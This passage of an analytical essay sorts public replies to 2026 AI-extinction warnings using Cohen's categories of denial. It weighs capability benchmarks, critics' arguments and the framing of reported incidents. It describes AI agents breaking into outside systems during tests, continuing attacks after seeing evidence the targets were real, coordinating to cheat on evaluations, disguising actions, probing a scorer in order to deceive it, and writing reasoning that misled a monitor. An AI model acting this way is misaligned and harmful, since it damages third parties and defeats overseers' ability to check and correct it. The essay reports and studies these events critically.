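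The trillion is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If the letter lowered the risk by one part in a billion, the expected benefit would be eight lives, which is well worth an evening. Nobody can measure the true number, so people who agree on the danger can honestly disagree about whether small actions are worthwhile. Developers can dispute their own number too, for example by arguing that less careful rivals would carry on without them. But a developer has a second reason to act that the shop worker lacks. Coxon accused the companies of gambling with other people's lives, and someone who creates a risk usually owes more to the people exposed to it than a bystander does.

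### Three harder replies

Someone who replies "It's probably 1 per cent" contradicts Hubinger's figure, so the reply is a literal denial of the warning as he stated it. The speaker has not denied that the risk is serious. One per cent over ten years is about 0.1 per cent a year, which is still around eight times the risk from cars and far above the level that Price thinks anyone could safely ignore. If the speaker adds "so we can forget about it", that second statement is an implicatory denial and needs its own defence.

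The speaker also has to defend the number. On the four-route method, someone reaches 1 per cent by giving each route about a 68 per cent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. If the estimate covers only a decade, someone who thinks dangerous systems are further off could reach the same figure with much less optimism. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the speaker reasoned in one of these ways or just picked a small number.

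At least two positions can lie behind the response "Today's harms matter more." Lambert thinks the probability of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he wants debate about AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and about biological risks. People who share his view put other harms first because they reject the forecast, so their denial is literal. Others might accept Hubinger's figure and still work on surveillance or unfair hiring software, because they can achieve something there. Their response is implicatory, and the arithmetic above shows how it could be right. To distinguish the two, an interviewer can ask, "Would you still say this if the 10 per cent were correct?" Someone who answers no was rejecting the forecast. Until the speaker answers, the fair code is "unclear".

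"So what can I do?" can be a sincere question or a way of shrugging off the warning. When Coxon's post spread, an arts reporter asked her friend Emily Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called this the question everyone should be asking. She complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down and proposed no new legislation. His mention of a possible temporary ban partly answers her, but he did not tell ordinary readers how to help bring one about. People cannot reject an implication that nobody has given them, so a sincere "what can I do?" is not coded as denial. One can test whether the question is sincere by suggesting something easy and possible and seeing whether the person considers it. Someone who turns down every suggestion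 without a reason has moved to implicatory denial.

### One speaker, several forms

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, responded to the warnings in a blog post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. No single label fits his response. He says he does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and create existential risk. This is a literal denial, which he bases on the view that such models are more uneven and limited than company press releases suggest.

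He also makes an interpretive denial by redescribing the danger. He thinks Hubinger is really talking about a narrow class of programs that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. But he still supports action. He says the companies should stop racing to make these systems more powerful, calls a boycott a good start and asks whether Congress should be next.

Newport rejects the extinction forecast but wants the companies restrained, as many of the people he disagrees with do. Coding him as a "literal denier" or as an ally of Coxon would miss one of these views, while coding each statement separately records both. Separate coding also allows for people who change their minds and for speakers who drop one objection and take up another during a conversation.

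### Two other ways to sort replies

Climate researchers have sorted similar responses into different categories. *Counteracting climate denial* (Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall, 2024) describes three: trend denial (the world is not warming), attribution denial (people are not the cause) and impact denial (the effects will not be bad). It places all three under Cohen's literal denial. A separate study of the British public distinguished doubts about climate science from response denial, the view that there is no need to respond. Response denial closely resembles implicatory denial.

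The climate categories show which factual claim someone doubts, unlike Cohen's single "literal" category. In the case of AI, a trend sceptic doubts that systems will keep getting more powerful, while an impact sceptic thinks powerful systems will do no great harm. New test results might persuade the trend sceptic but should not change the impact sceptic's mind.

Attribution translates less neatly to AI, since everyone agrees that people build it. The nearest equivalent is doubt about whether a system's own behaviour or careless staff caused an incident. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if an AI system clearly caused it, and that people will always be tempted to blame human error. The attribution can also change with the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic described three break-ins by its models mainly as operational failures. In September, after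 finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

The climate scheme has no separate place for disputes about meaning, and adding Cohen's forms does not cleanly separate literal from interpretive denial. Mendy and colleagues count "the climate is changing, but this is not a crisis" as interpretive and denial of the bad effects as literal. "AI will do some damage, but nothing we can't handle" could be either, which makes these categories hard to turn into survey questions.

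*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sorted the objections he heard from technical audiences into three kinds. The first is denial, which means saying the problem cannot be real. The second is deflection, which means accepting that the problem is real but arguing against working on it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more or because it is best not to mention it. The third is proposing an oversimplified solution, such as "Can't we just put it in a box?"

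Cohen's scheme fits this last kind poorly, because a person who proposes a quick fix has not rejected anything. One reader who commented on Newport's post had been angry about AI for a year and a half, could not understand why nobody had set limits, and ended by asking whether we couldn't "just unplug it". The commenter accepted the danger, was upset by it and wanted action, but underestimated how hard the problem might be. Russell granted that some quick fixes come close to identifying the true nature of the problem, so they deserve a technical answer.

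| Reply | Cohen | Climate research | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They'll never take over anything." | Literal | Trend | Denial |
| "The break-ins were badly run tests." | Interpretive | Attribution | Denial, if offered as proof that there is no problem |
| "They're talking up the share price." | Literal, about the developers' beliefs only | No category | No category |
| "It's probably 1 per cent." | Literal, about the figure only | No clear category | Denial only if it means "not a real problem" |
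| "Today's harms matter more." | Implicatory, if the speaker accepts the risk | Response | Deflection |
| "So what can I do?" | None, if the question is sincere | None | Deflection, if it means "nothing can work" |
| "Can't we just unplug it?" | None | None | Oversimplified solution |

Cohen's scheme does better with an objection that Yampolskiy lists as "Let the Smarter Beings Win". Someone who says this may accept that AI will replace humanity and see nothing wrong with it. That person does not dispute the trend or its effects, and is not offering a solution. Cohen's implicatory form includes denying moral implications, so it covers this objection.

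## Literal denial: claims that AI cannot be that capable or dangerous

"AI isn't powerful enough for that" can be a statement about today's systems or about every system anyone will ever build. People often mix both with a prediction that AI will not kill everyone by some date. All of these contradict the factual part of a warning like Hubinger's, so all are literal denials in Cohen's broad sense, but they need different evidence:

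1. "AI cannot do what people say it does now." Anyone with access to the systems can check this today.
2. "AI will never be powerful enough to threaten humanity." A single dangerous system would refute this, but tests of existing systems cannot confirm it.
3. "AI will not kill everyone by 2030." People can confirm this in 2031. If it is false, nobody will be left to say so.

The tense and date of a claim usually show whether it is about AI at the time or about what AI will ever be able to do. Someone who says "it can't even count the letters in a word, so it will never take over" is using evidence about the present to support a conclusion about the entire future. It is just as easy to read too much into a record score, which refutes the claim that AI could not pass a test but does not show that AI will become dangerous.

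Capability denial means rejecting AI catastrophe arguments by claiming that AI is not, or will not become, powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who disputes only when the catastrophe would happen is not denying capability, and may think that AI is already very powerful.

### Why capability denial might spread

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would end life on Earth. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, most people do not believe anyone can or will build superintelligence, so they are less scared than Yudkowsky and Soares.

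In an online discussion among people who worry about AI catastrophe, one participant predicted that this disbelief could harden until the public denied abilities that nobody familiar with AI disputes, even while AI was transforming society. One reason was that many people assume a thing they hate must also be bad at its job. Another was that people have little contact with strong systems. Those who dislike AI avoid it, businesses hesitate to use it where customers would complain, and the systems that customers do meet on the phone tend to be the cheapest. A third was that AI's achievements are hard to see. It takes some background to appreciate a prediction of a protein's shape, whereas anyone could tell that a robot had made good coffee. Another participant added that people who never learned how little computers used to understand may see a chatbot as a slightly better search engine.

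The participant who made the prediction admitted the evidence was weak. The main example was Reddit users who dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated. Some robot footage is computer-generated, and anyone who calls a video AI-made concedes that AI can make convincing videos. Threads in which people feared losing their jobs to AI were just as easy to find, and the participant had found no polls on the subject.

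Others objected to the prediction itself. One expected almost everyone to change their minds as systems improved, and thought people were more likely to forget that they had ever called AI stupid. Another pointed out that outsiders see the people predicting extinction as the small group with a fringe belief. The same person thought campaigners need not put much effort into proving AI dangerous, because most of the public already expects it to cause other harms, such as lost jobs. A volunteer who talks to strangers about AI risk did report that the most common objection was that AI would not be very powerful, but had also found people more willing to discuss extinction than earlier in the year.

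Dislike could equally make people quick to believe that AI is dangerous, so its overall effect is unclear. Explaining why a belief might spread also does not show that it is false. One participant in the discussion had seen critics argue that people should disbelieve in AI's abilities because their disbelief would help to burst an investment bubble. This comes close to denial in the strict sense, because anyone who takes that advice is choosing a belief for its effects, whatever the evidence.

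### What the ARC-AGI-3 results can settle

Many people claim that current AI systems only repeat what they have seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this claim because it consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

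| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | No score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in how much the model can remember. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can reuse previous work.

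Memory settings can make a large difference to a model's benchmark scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level. With the two memory settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

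Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew a more sceptical conclusion from the gap between the September scores. The objection matters for ranking models, because better memory software gives a model an advantage. It is much weaker support for the claim that AI cannot solve unfamiliar problems, because the harness did not supply the solutions and human players also remember their own reasoning. Claims about what AI cannot do also cover whole systems, including any software that people attach to the model. Even without the extra memory, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent in eight months.

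Good results do not depend on OpenAI either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winners of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 per cent with an open-source system that can run offline. GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person ARC Prize had tested.

Results in mathematics also contradict the claim that AI only repeats its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, so it had no published proof to copy.

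These results do not show that AI can do everything a person can. ARC Prize reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, and its games cover only part of that. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about failures alongside the perfect score. A user who says "it got my spreadsheet wrong" may be right, but it does not follow that the system must also fail at everything harder, because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

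### The argument that general AI is a myth

The claim that AI will never be powerful enough to be dangerous needs a reason that would still hold if test scores kept improving. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, offered one in 2025 when he called AGI an unscientific myth. He attributed the fear of extinction to three errors: believing that a machine can have "general" intelligence, crediting machines with goals and a will to survive, and assuming that superior calculation would bring unlimited power over resources and institutions.

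The first part of this argument is strongest as a point about measurement. People can measure how well a system plays chess or writes code, but if "general intelligence" is not one measurable quantity, nobody can extend a line on a graph until it reaches superintelligence. The results of 2026 do not answer that conceptual point, but they do count against the idea that each machine will stay confined to a narrow skill. OpenAI describes one model that leads or nearly leads in mathematics, hacking, puzzle games and office work, so language models' arithmetic mistakes are outdated evidence of their narrowness. The catastrophe argument also does not depend on calling a system "general", only on the system being good enough at planning, hacking, persuasion and research to overcome human resistance.

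Later tests also bear on the objection about goals. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they would go beyond what it had authorised. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time. A system can overstep while pursuing the task that people gave it, without desires or a survival instinct, and misalignment includes using means that developers would reject. GPT-6 Astra never overstepped in the test. These results weaken the claim that machines cannot depart from their instructions, but they also give some support to the hope that engineers can stop them, at least in situations like those tested.

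The objection about power holds up best. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar point against Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Understanding the world and acting on it are distinct abilities, so this definition assumes part of what they need to prove. Solving every puzzle would not show that a model could run a mine or command an army. Defenders of the catastrophe argument can reply that people would supply many of these abilities by giving AI systems money, computers and authority, though whether they would supply enough depends on institutions as much as on the machines.

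### Marcus's case against extinction by 2030

Someone can reject the date without assuming any limit to AI's eventual abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, did so two days after Coxon resigned. A week earlier, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had called the new model impressive and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance, so his position is not capability denial about present systems. He said that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI, that the key question was how robust the model's abilities were, and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also doubted that the world was ready for the risks.

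In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responded to Coxon's television interview with Cooper, a CNN presenter. Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career and thought him well placed to describe what people at AI companies believe. But Marcus did not think technical expertise qualified those people to predict how the rest of the world would behave.

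Marcus's argument has three parts. A takeover would require machines motivated to take over, and he did not believe they were trying to or would be soon. It would also require superintelligence, which he said did not exist yet but presumably would eventually. Even if machines had both, and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. Marcus had never seen anyone worried about AI catastrophe give a sophisticated explanation. He thought they were imagining a war between people and machines while knowing nothing about how wars work, and he found Yudkowsky and Soares weakest on this point.

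In an earlier essay, Marcus had doubted extinction partly because people are resourceful and live all over the globe. He noted that even Covid killed only about one person in a thousand, and that extinction would require killing everyone, not just most people.

Kaveh (2026) develops the practical side of this objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He is a physicist and science-fiction writer who had always assumed that superintelligence was possible. In the *AI 2027* scenario he examines, a system called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh replies that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that somebody would notice the preparations for a simultaneous worldwide attack. People who predict extinction often compare the situation to chess, where we can be sure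 that a much stronger player will win without knowing which moves they will make. He thinks the comparison fails because physical work involves delays and shortages that intelligence cannot remove.

These are good reasons to doubt a particular scenario and a short deadline, but they are less decisive against extinction in general. An attacker with an engineered virus would have to transport far less material than one building factories across the prairies, and Covid is a weak guide to a disease designed to kill. Human institutions also kept working throughout the pandemic, which an intelligent attacker would try to prevent. But the people predicting extinction have to show that such an attack could reach everyone. If they say that a superintelligence would find a way, they are assuming the power that Marcus and Kaveh question.

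Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, rejects Coxon's warning more flatly, calling it preposterous and dependent on technology that does not exist. He too demands to know how AI would kill everyone. To show how people exaggerate tiny chances, he cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, could not show that AI could definitely create an extinction threat in any of the scenarios it examined, but could not rule one out. Hamiel is right that failing to rule out a threat does not make it likely, but it does not make the chance tiny either, and he gives no estimate of that chance.

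He also distinguishes being dead from being disempowered, and says his estimate of doom is above zero if it includes disempowerment. An AI catastrophe argument can predict either outcome, so even if Marcus and Kaveh are right about the last survivors, people could still be alive but no longer in control. Marcus has a related worry about control by companies. He wrote that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done, and he blamed talk of extinction for attracting investors to them.

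The results published after Marcus's post, the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in November and the rise on the standard setup, are evidence that AI systems are still improving quickly. They make his belief that superintelligence is not close somewhat harder to hold, although a test with a perfect score can no longer measure further progress. They do not show that any system wants to take over, and they do not answer his question about how everyone would die. A December 2025 Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had identified similar gaps: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system arrived.

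### Denial or disagreement about a forecast

"Literal denial" fits best when someone rejects a result that anyone can check. A person who says in December 2026 that no AI can solve an unfamiliar puzzle is wrong, but they may only be out of date, since the leading models could barely score on ARC-AGI-3 that spring. Showing them the newer results is a fair way to find out. If they call the results fake without looking, that is some evidence that they are avoiding the information. If they name another task that AI cannot do, the critic should check whether their conclusion ever depended on the first task.

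"Disagreement about a forecast" is more accurate when the speaker accepts the record and gives reasons for expecting a different future, as Marcus does. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes a passage in which he says that he disagrees with Coxon "around timing" but finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible. He also put some of his doubts to the test at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks that AI might master.

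A researcher who follows Cohen's scheme would still code Marcus's rejection of the 2030 date as literal denial, because he rejects a predicted fact. The researcher should also record which prediction he rejects, or readers will group him with people who think chatbots are a trick. Mueller's objection needs a different description, because part of it concerns whether "general intelligence" means anything, and people can disagree about that while expecting the same events.

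Hamiel makes claims about both the future and the present in the same post. His demand for a mechanism is part of a dispute about the future, but he also says there is no evidence today for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Developers already use AI to write code for its successors and to help with the research, so there is evidence for part of the process. This does not establish the sudden takeoff he doubts.

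## Interpretive denial: accepting the facts and changing their meaning

Someone can accept the facts about what AI systems have done and still reject the warnings by interpreting the events differently. In 2026 several companies confirmed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computers during tests. People disagreed about whether to call this a misconfiguration, an accident, misalignment or a step towards a takeover.

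The choice matters because people decide what to do about an event based on how they classify it. If a break-in was a misconfiguration, engineers can correct the settings and carry on, but if the model was misaligned, that leaves the fault in the model. Interpretive denial moves an event out of an alarming class. A new name can do this openly, as when an "attack" becomes an "accident". A euphemism, such as saying that agents "interacted with" a website, leaves the class vague. A technical term can be exact and still calm people, because most don't know what it covers.

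Any of these words may also be accurate. A reader can test a new name by working out what would be different if it were correct instead of the old one, and then checking for that difference. If "transfer of populations" meant something milder than "expulsion", for example, some of the people would have been free to stay. If nobody can point to such a difference, the speaker has changed only the tone.

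### How Anthropic tested "operational failure"

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three break-ins by its Claude models as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company had grounds for this. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models were trying to complete the assigned exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so those details did not clearly prove that a target was real.

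If this explanation was right, a model that attacked real systems because it took them for props should stop once it had good evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested this by rerunning the models from partway through the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence they were given.

| Model | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the internet was real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked |
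| Claude Mythos 5 | Gave it unambiguous evidence | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | Reran the incident | It usually kept attacking, although it had stopped the first time |

The first result counts against the July explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, the copies were also much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its earlier reading and instead attributed the behaviour to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

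Another case can't be blamed on misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. The model still took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

"Misconfiguration" does explain how the models reached real targets, but not why they kept attacking them. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. The word becomes a denial when someone uses it to answer both questions. The second question also applies to OpenAI, which blamed a misconfiguration when its models reached the internet during outside testing.

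Anthropic's new interpretation also has limits. The models kept to their assigned task, each worked alone, and none tried to hide what it had done. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Nobody knows how well these figures apply to real systems.

A wrong description can also mislead an overseer. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described real systems as simulated. When Anthropic later ran the transcript through monitoring software designed to catch reckless behaviour, the software missed the attack because it relied on that description.

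### "Benign", "misaligned" and "rogue"

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's first incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, as misaligned behaviour and a "warning shot". On 11 September the company confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a public software repository. Futrelle reports that researchers had found some 2,000 malicious packages and attempts to steal credentials there, while OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign".

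"Benign" could mean that the agents were doing something innocent or that they did no harm. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives evidence on both. Many of the packages collected public documents from British government websites, apparently for a research task, which fits the innocent reading. But the agents also tried to steal access keys, and one left a note in its code calling it "malicious". In May, a member of the RubyGems security team announced "a major malicious attack". The team paused new sign-ups and worked on the problem for hours, so the agents did some harm even if they stole nothing. "Malicious" may also mislead, because it suggests an intent to do damage.

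How OpenAI classified another incident affected whom it told. Its agents had taken over a German wiki and, according to Fortune (2026), used it to share tips on cheating in the company's tests. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications. It considered the wiki incident a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already shared, and did not announce it. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed its involvement within a day of making the connection. "Misalignment" was the more alarming of two labels at Anthropic, but the less urgent one at OpenAI, because OpenAI left misalignment to research publications. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

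Two labels can also differ because they cover different events. On 25 September OpenAI told reporters about "misaligned model activity" in which its agents had used public information on government websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce described "additional rogue activity", some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Transluce's harsher term covered more events, including a crude, failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website.

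Two experts discussing the same attack disagreed about whether to call the AI system "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word because the system had done what people asked it to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of a model with malicious goals of its own. Neither thought the system had turned on its makers, but they disagreed about whether a system that hacks another company to pass a test is doing as it was told. Hobbhahn's position is stronger, since nobody at OpenAI would have approved that method.

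### An ordinary failure or half a takeover

Both men were discussing what looked like one agent searching for hidden answers. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. The details could still change, because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material.

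The writer Venkatesh Rao describes the argument that followed as an "interpretive dispute". Views ranged from people who described the birth of an autonomous machine civilisation to security sceptics who saw badly isolated software and an irresponsible test.

If the sceptics are right, ordinary precautions should remove most of the danger, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions from its public products. But better isolation would only limit what agents could reach, without changing their inclination to recruit one another and falsify their records.

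Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a passage Futrelle quotes that, compared with earlier incidents, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, because no takeover has ever happened. The agents METR studied were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power. People can exaggerate an event by renaming it as easily as they can play it down. But Cotra also made a prediction that her critics can check. She thinks that within about six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company.

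"Normal accident" is another name that sounds more soothing than it is. The term appears in the title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The sociologist Charles Perrow coined it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce even when people are careful, so anyone who accepts this description should expect more incidents.

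### Rereading the warnings themselves

People also reinterpret the warnings as advertising, an industry myth or a distraction, while accepting that Coxon and Hubinger said AI could kill everyone, and perhaps that both meant it.

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best case that warnings of AI catastrophe work as advertising, because it does not require anyone to be lying. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations. Investors on that scale want the most powerful technology in history, and a product capable of wiping out civilisation would surely be capable of routine office work such as email. He recalls that public figures including Elon Musk issued similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of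 dollars of further investment. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and that the risks may also be real.

Some commentators read the incident reports the same way. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who paraphrased Anthropic's disclosure as "We got 3", mocking it as a boast that the company had beaten OpenAI.

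If danger is good advertising, companies should be keen to publicise it. Yet OpenAI did not announce the wiki incident, which Reuters reported it had known about for weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns to Congress but left that threat out. A defender of the marketing reading can plausibly reply that companies advertise future power and hide present blunders, but then both publicity and silence fit the theory, and neither is evidence for it.

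Ball is more interested in who counts as an expert than in share sales. He complains that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best and hardly asked where their claims came from. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball thinks technology companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and now seem to believe their own myth. He says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not about probabilities.

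This helps to explain how a figure with no published calculation spread so widely, but it explains less convincingly where the idea came from. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which appeared before OpenAI existed. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that the two told Altman and Musk before OpenAI's founding that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. The industry may have amplified the idea, but did not invent it. A legislator also cannot ignore the probabilities, because how much to spend on preventing a disaster depends partly on how likely it is.

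Kayser-Bril, who writes for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. His best evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. He says that European Commission documents from as late as 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, technology executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then observed one. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning from the heads of AI companies and, seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that executives planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was working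 and kept telling it.

The sequence fits his explanation, but it cannot show that the warnings caused the change, since companies had many other ways to lobby against the Act. Better evidence would be that governments that talk more about extinction do less about present harms. Even that would concern only the effect of the warnings, and the danger could be real even if someone takes advantage of it.

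The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book replies in general terms that we can't learn how very intelligent machines would behave from whether executives profit from talking about danger. As Price allows, motives do matter when a claim rests on the speaker's credibility. Hubinger gave only a number, while METR published counts, methods and examples. METR depended on OpenAI for access to the records, but readers can examine METR's reasoning without first deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

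### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed reinterpretation in *AI as Normal Technology*, and their argument does not depend on anyone's motives. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal even though both transformed society. They reject the habit, shared by hopeful and fearful forecasts, of treating AI almost as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They intend "AI is normal technology" to describe current systems, predict the foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat AI.

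Their argument depends on the difference between what a system can do and what happens when organisations try to use it. Anyone can open a chatbot today, but a hospital or a bank needs far longer to build one into its work. According to daily.dev's summary of a later guide to the essay, they expect these barriers to adoption to matter more to society than raw capability. The Austin ML Journal Club welcomed the essay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), partly because its members recognised the gap between benchmark results and the same models' performance in production. If the theory is right, models can achieve impressive test scores for years while their effects arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond.

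Calling the RubyGems attack "benign" did not help anyone predict the next incident, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's theory makes predictions that could turn out wrong. It predicts that important uses of AI will spread slowly, that higher scores will not quickly turn into power over the world, and that people will be able to keep control by fairly familiar means. Critics can reject one part without rejecting the rest, for instance by accepting its description of present AI but not its predictions. Accepting the theory also means supporting careful deployment and stronger institutional safeguards, so it does not excuse doing nothing.

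The theory combines two of Cohen's forms of denial. Its description of AI is consistent with the facts about what AI can do but gives them a less alarming meaning, which is interpretive denial. Its prediction contradicts forecasts of a superintelligent takeover, which is literal denial.

The 2026 incidents are some evidence against the theory. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Slow adoption cannot protect people from a system that does damage before anyone adopts it. Electrical equipment can also cause harm during testing, but it does not organise hundreds of other machines. In the theory's favour, the incidents exposed familiar weaknesses such as poor isolation and missing monitors. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach,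 although it had improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation.

Supporters of the theory also face questions about motive. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to the same wish. That might explain why people share the essay, but its defenders still have to answer the critique's list of flaws.

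Narayanan and Kapoor have said they found it strange that interest in their essay rose after the release of GPT-5, since a single product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole trajectory. That is sensible for one release, but a long run of releases ought to count as evidence. Someone who would call AI normal whatever it did would not be basing that view on evidence.

### When the new meaning is the right one

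People often come to understand an event by reinterpreting it. The Hugging Face attack at first looked like an attempt to steal answers, but that didn't explain why many agents carried on for days after they had the correct ones. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. This interpretation explains why they carried on. It is also more disturbing, since it involves agents working out how to deceive the people checking them.

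If a new name for an event is correct, it should also apply to similar events involving other people. In July Anthropic contrasted its own incidents with OpenAI's, partly on the basis that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. This was a real difference in how the models got out, but it did not establish whether Claude would behave better behind a barrier. Anthropic later built tests inspired partly by OpenAI's incident. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave the test environment or act against outsiders.

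Companies have an interest in using the milder name for their own failures, which is a reason to test that name before accepting it, but not to assume the harsher one is true. The evidence that would settle a forecast may not exist yet. Someone who thinks AI will remain a normal technology, and can say what would change their mind, is not in denial in the strict sense, even if they turn out to be wrong.

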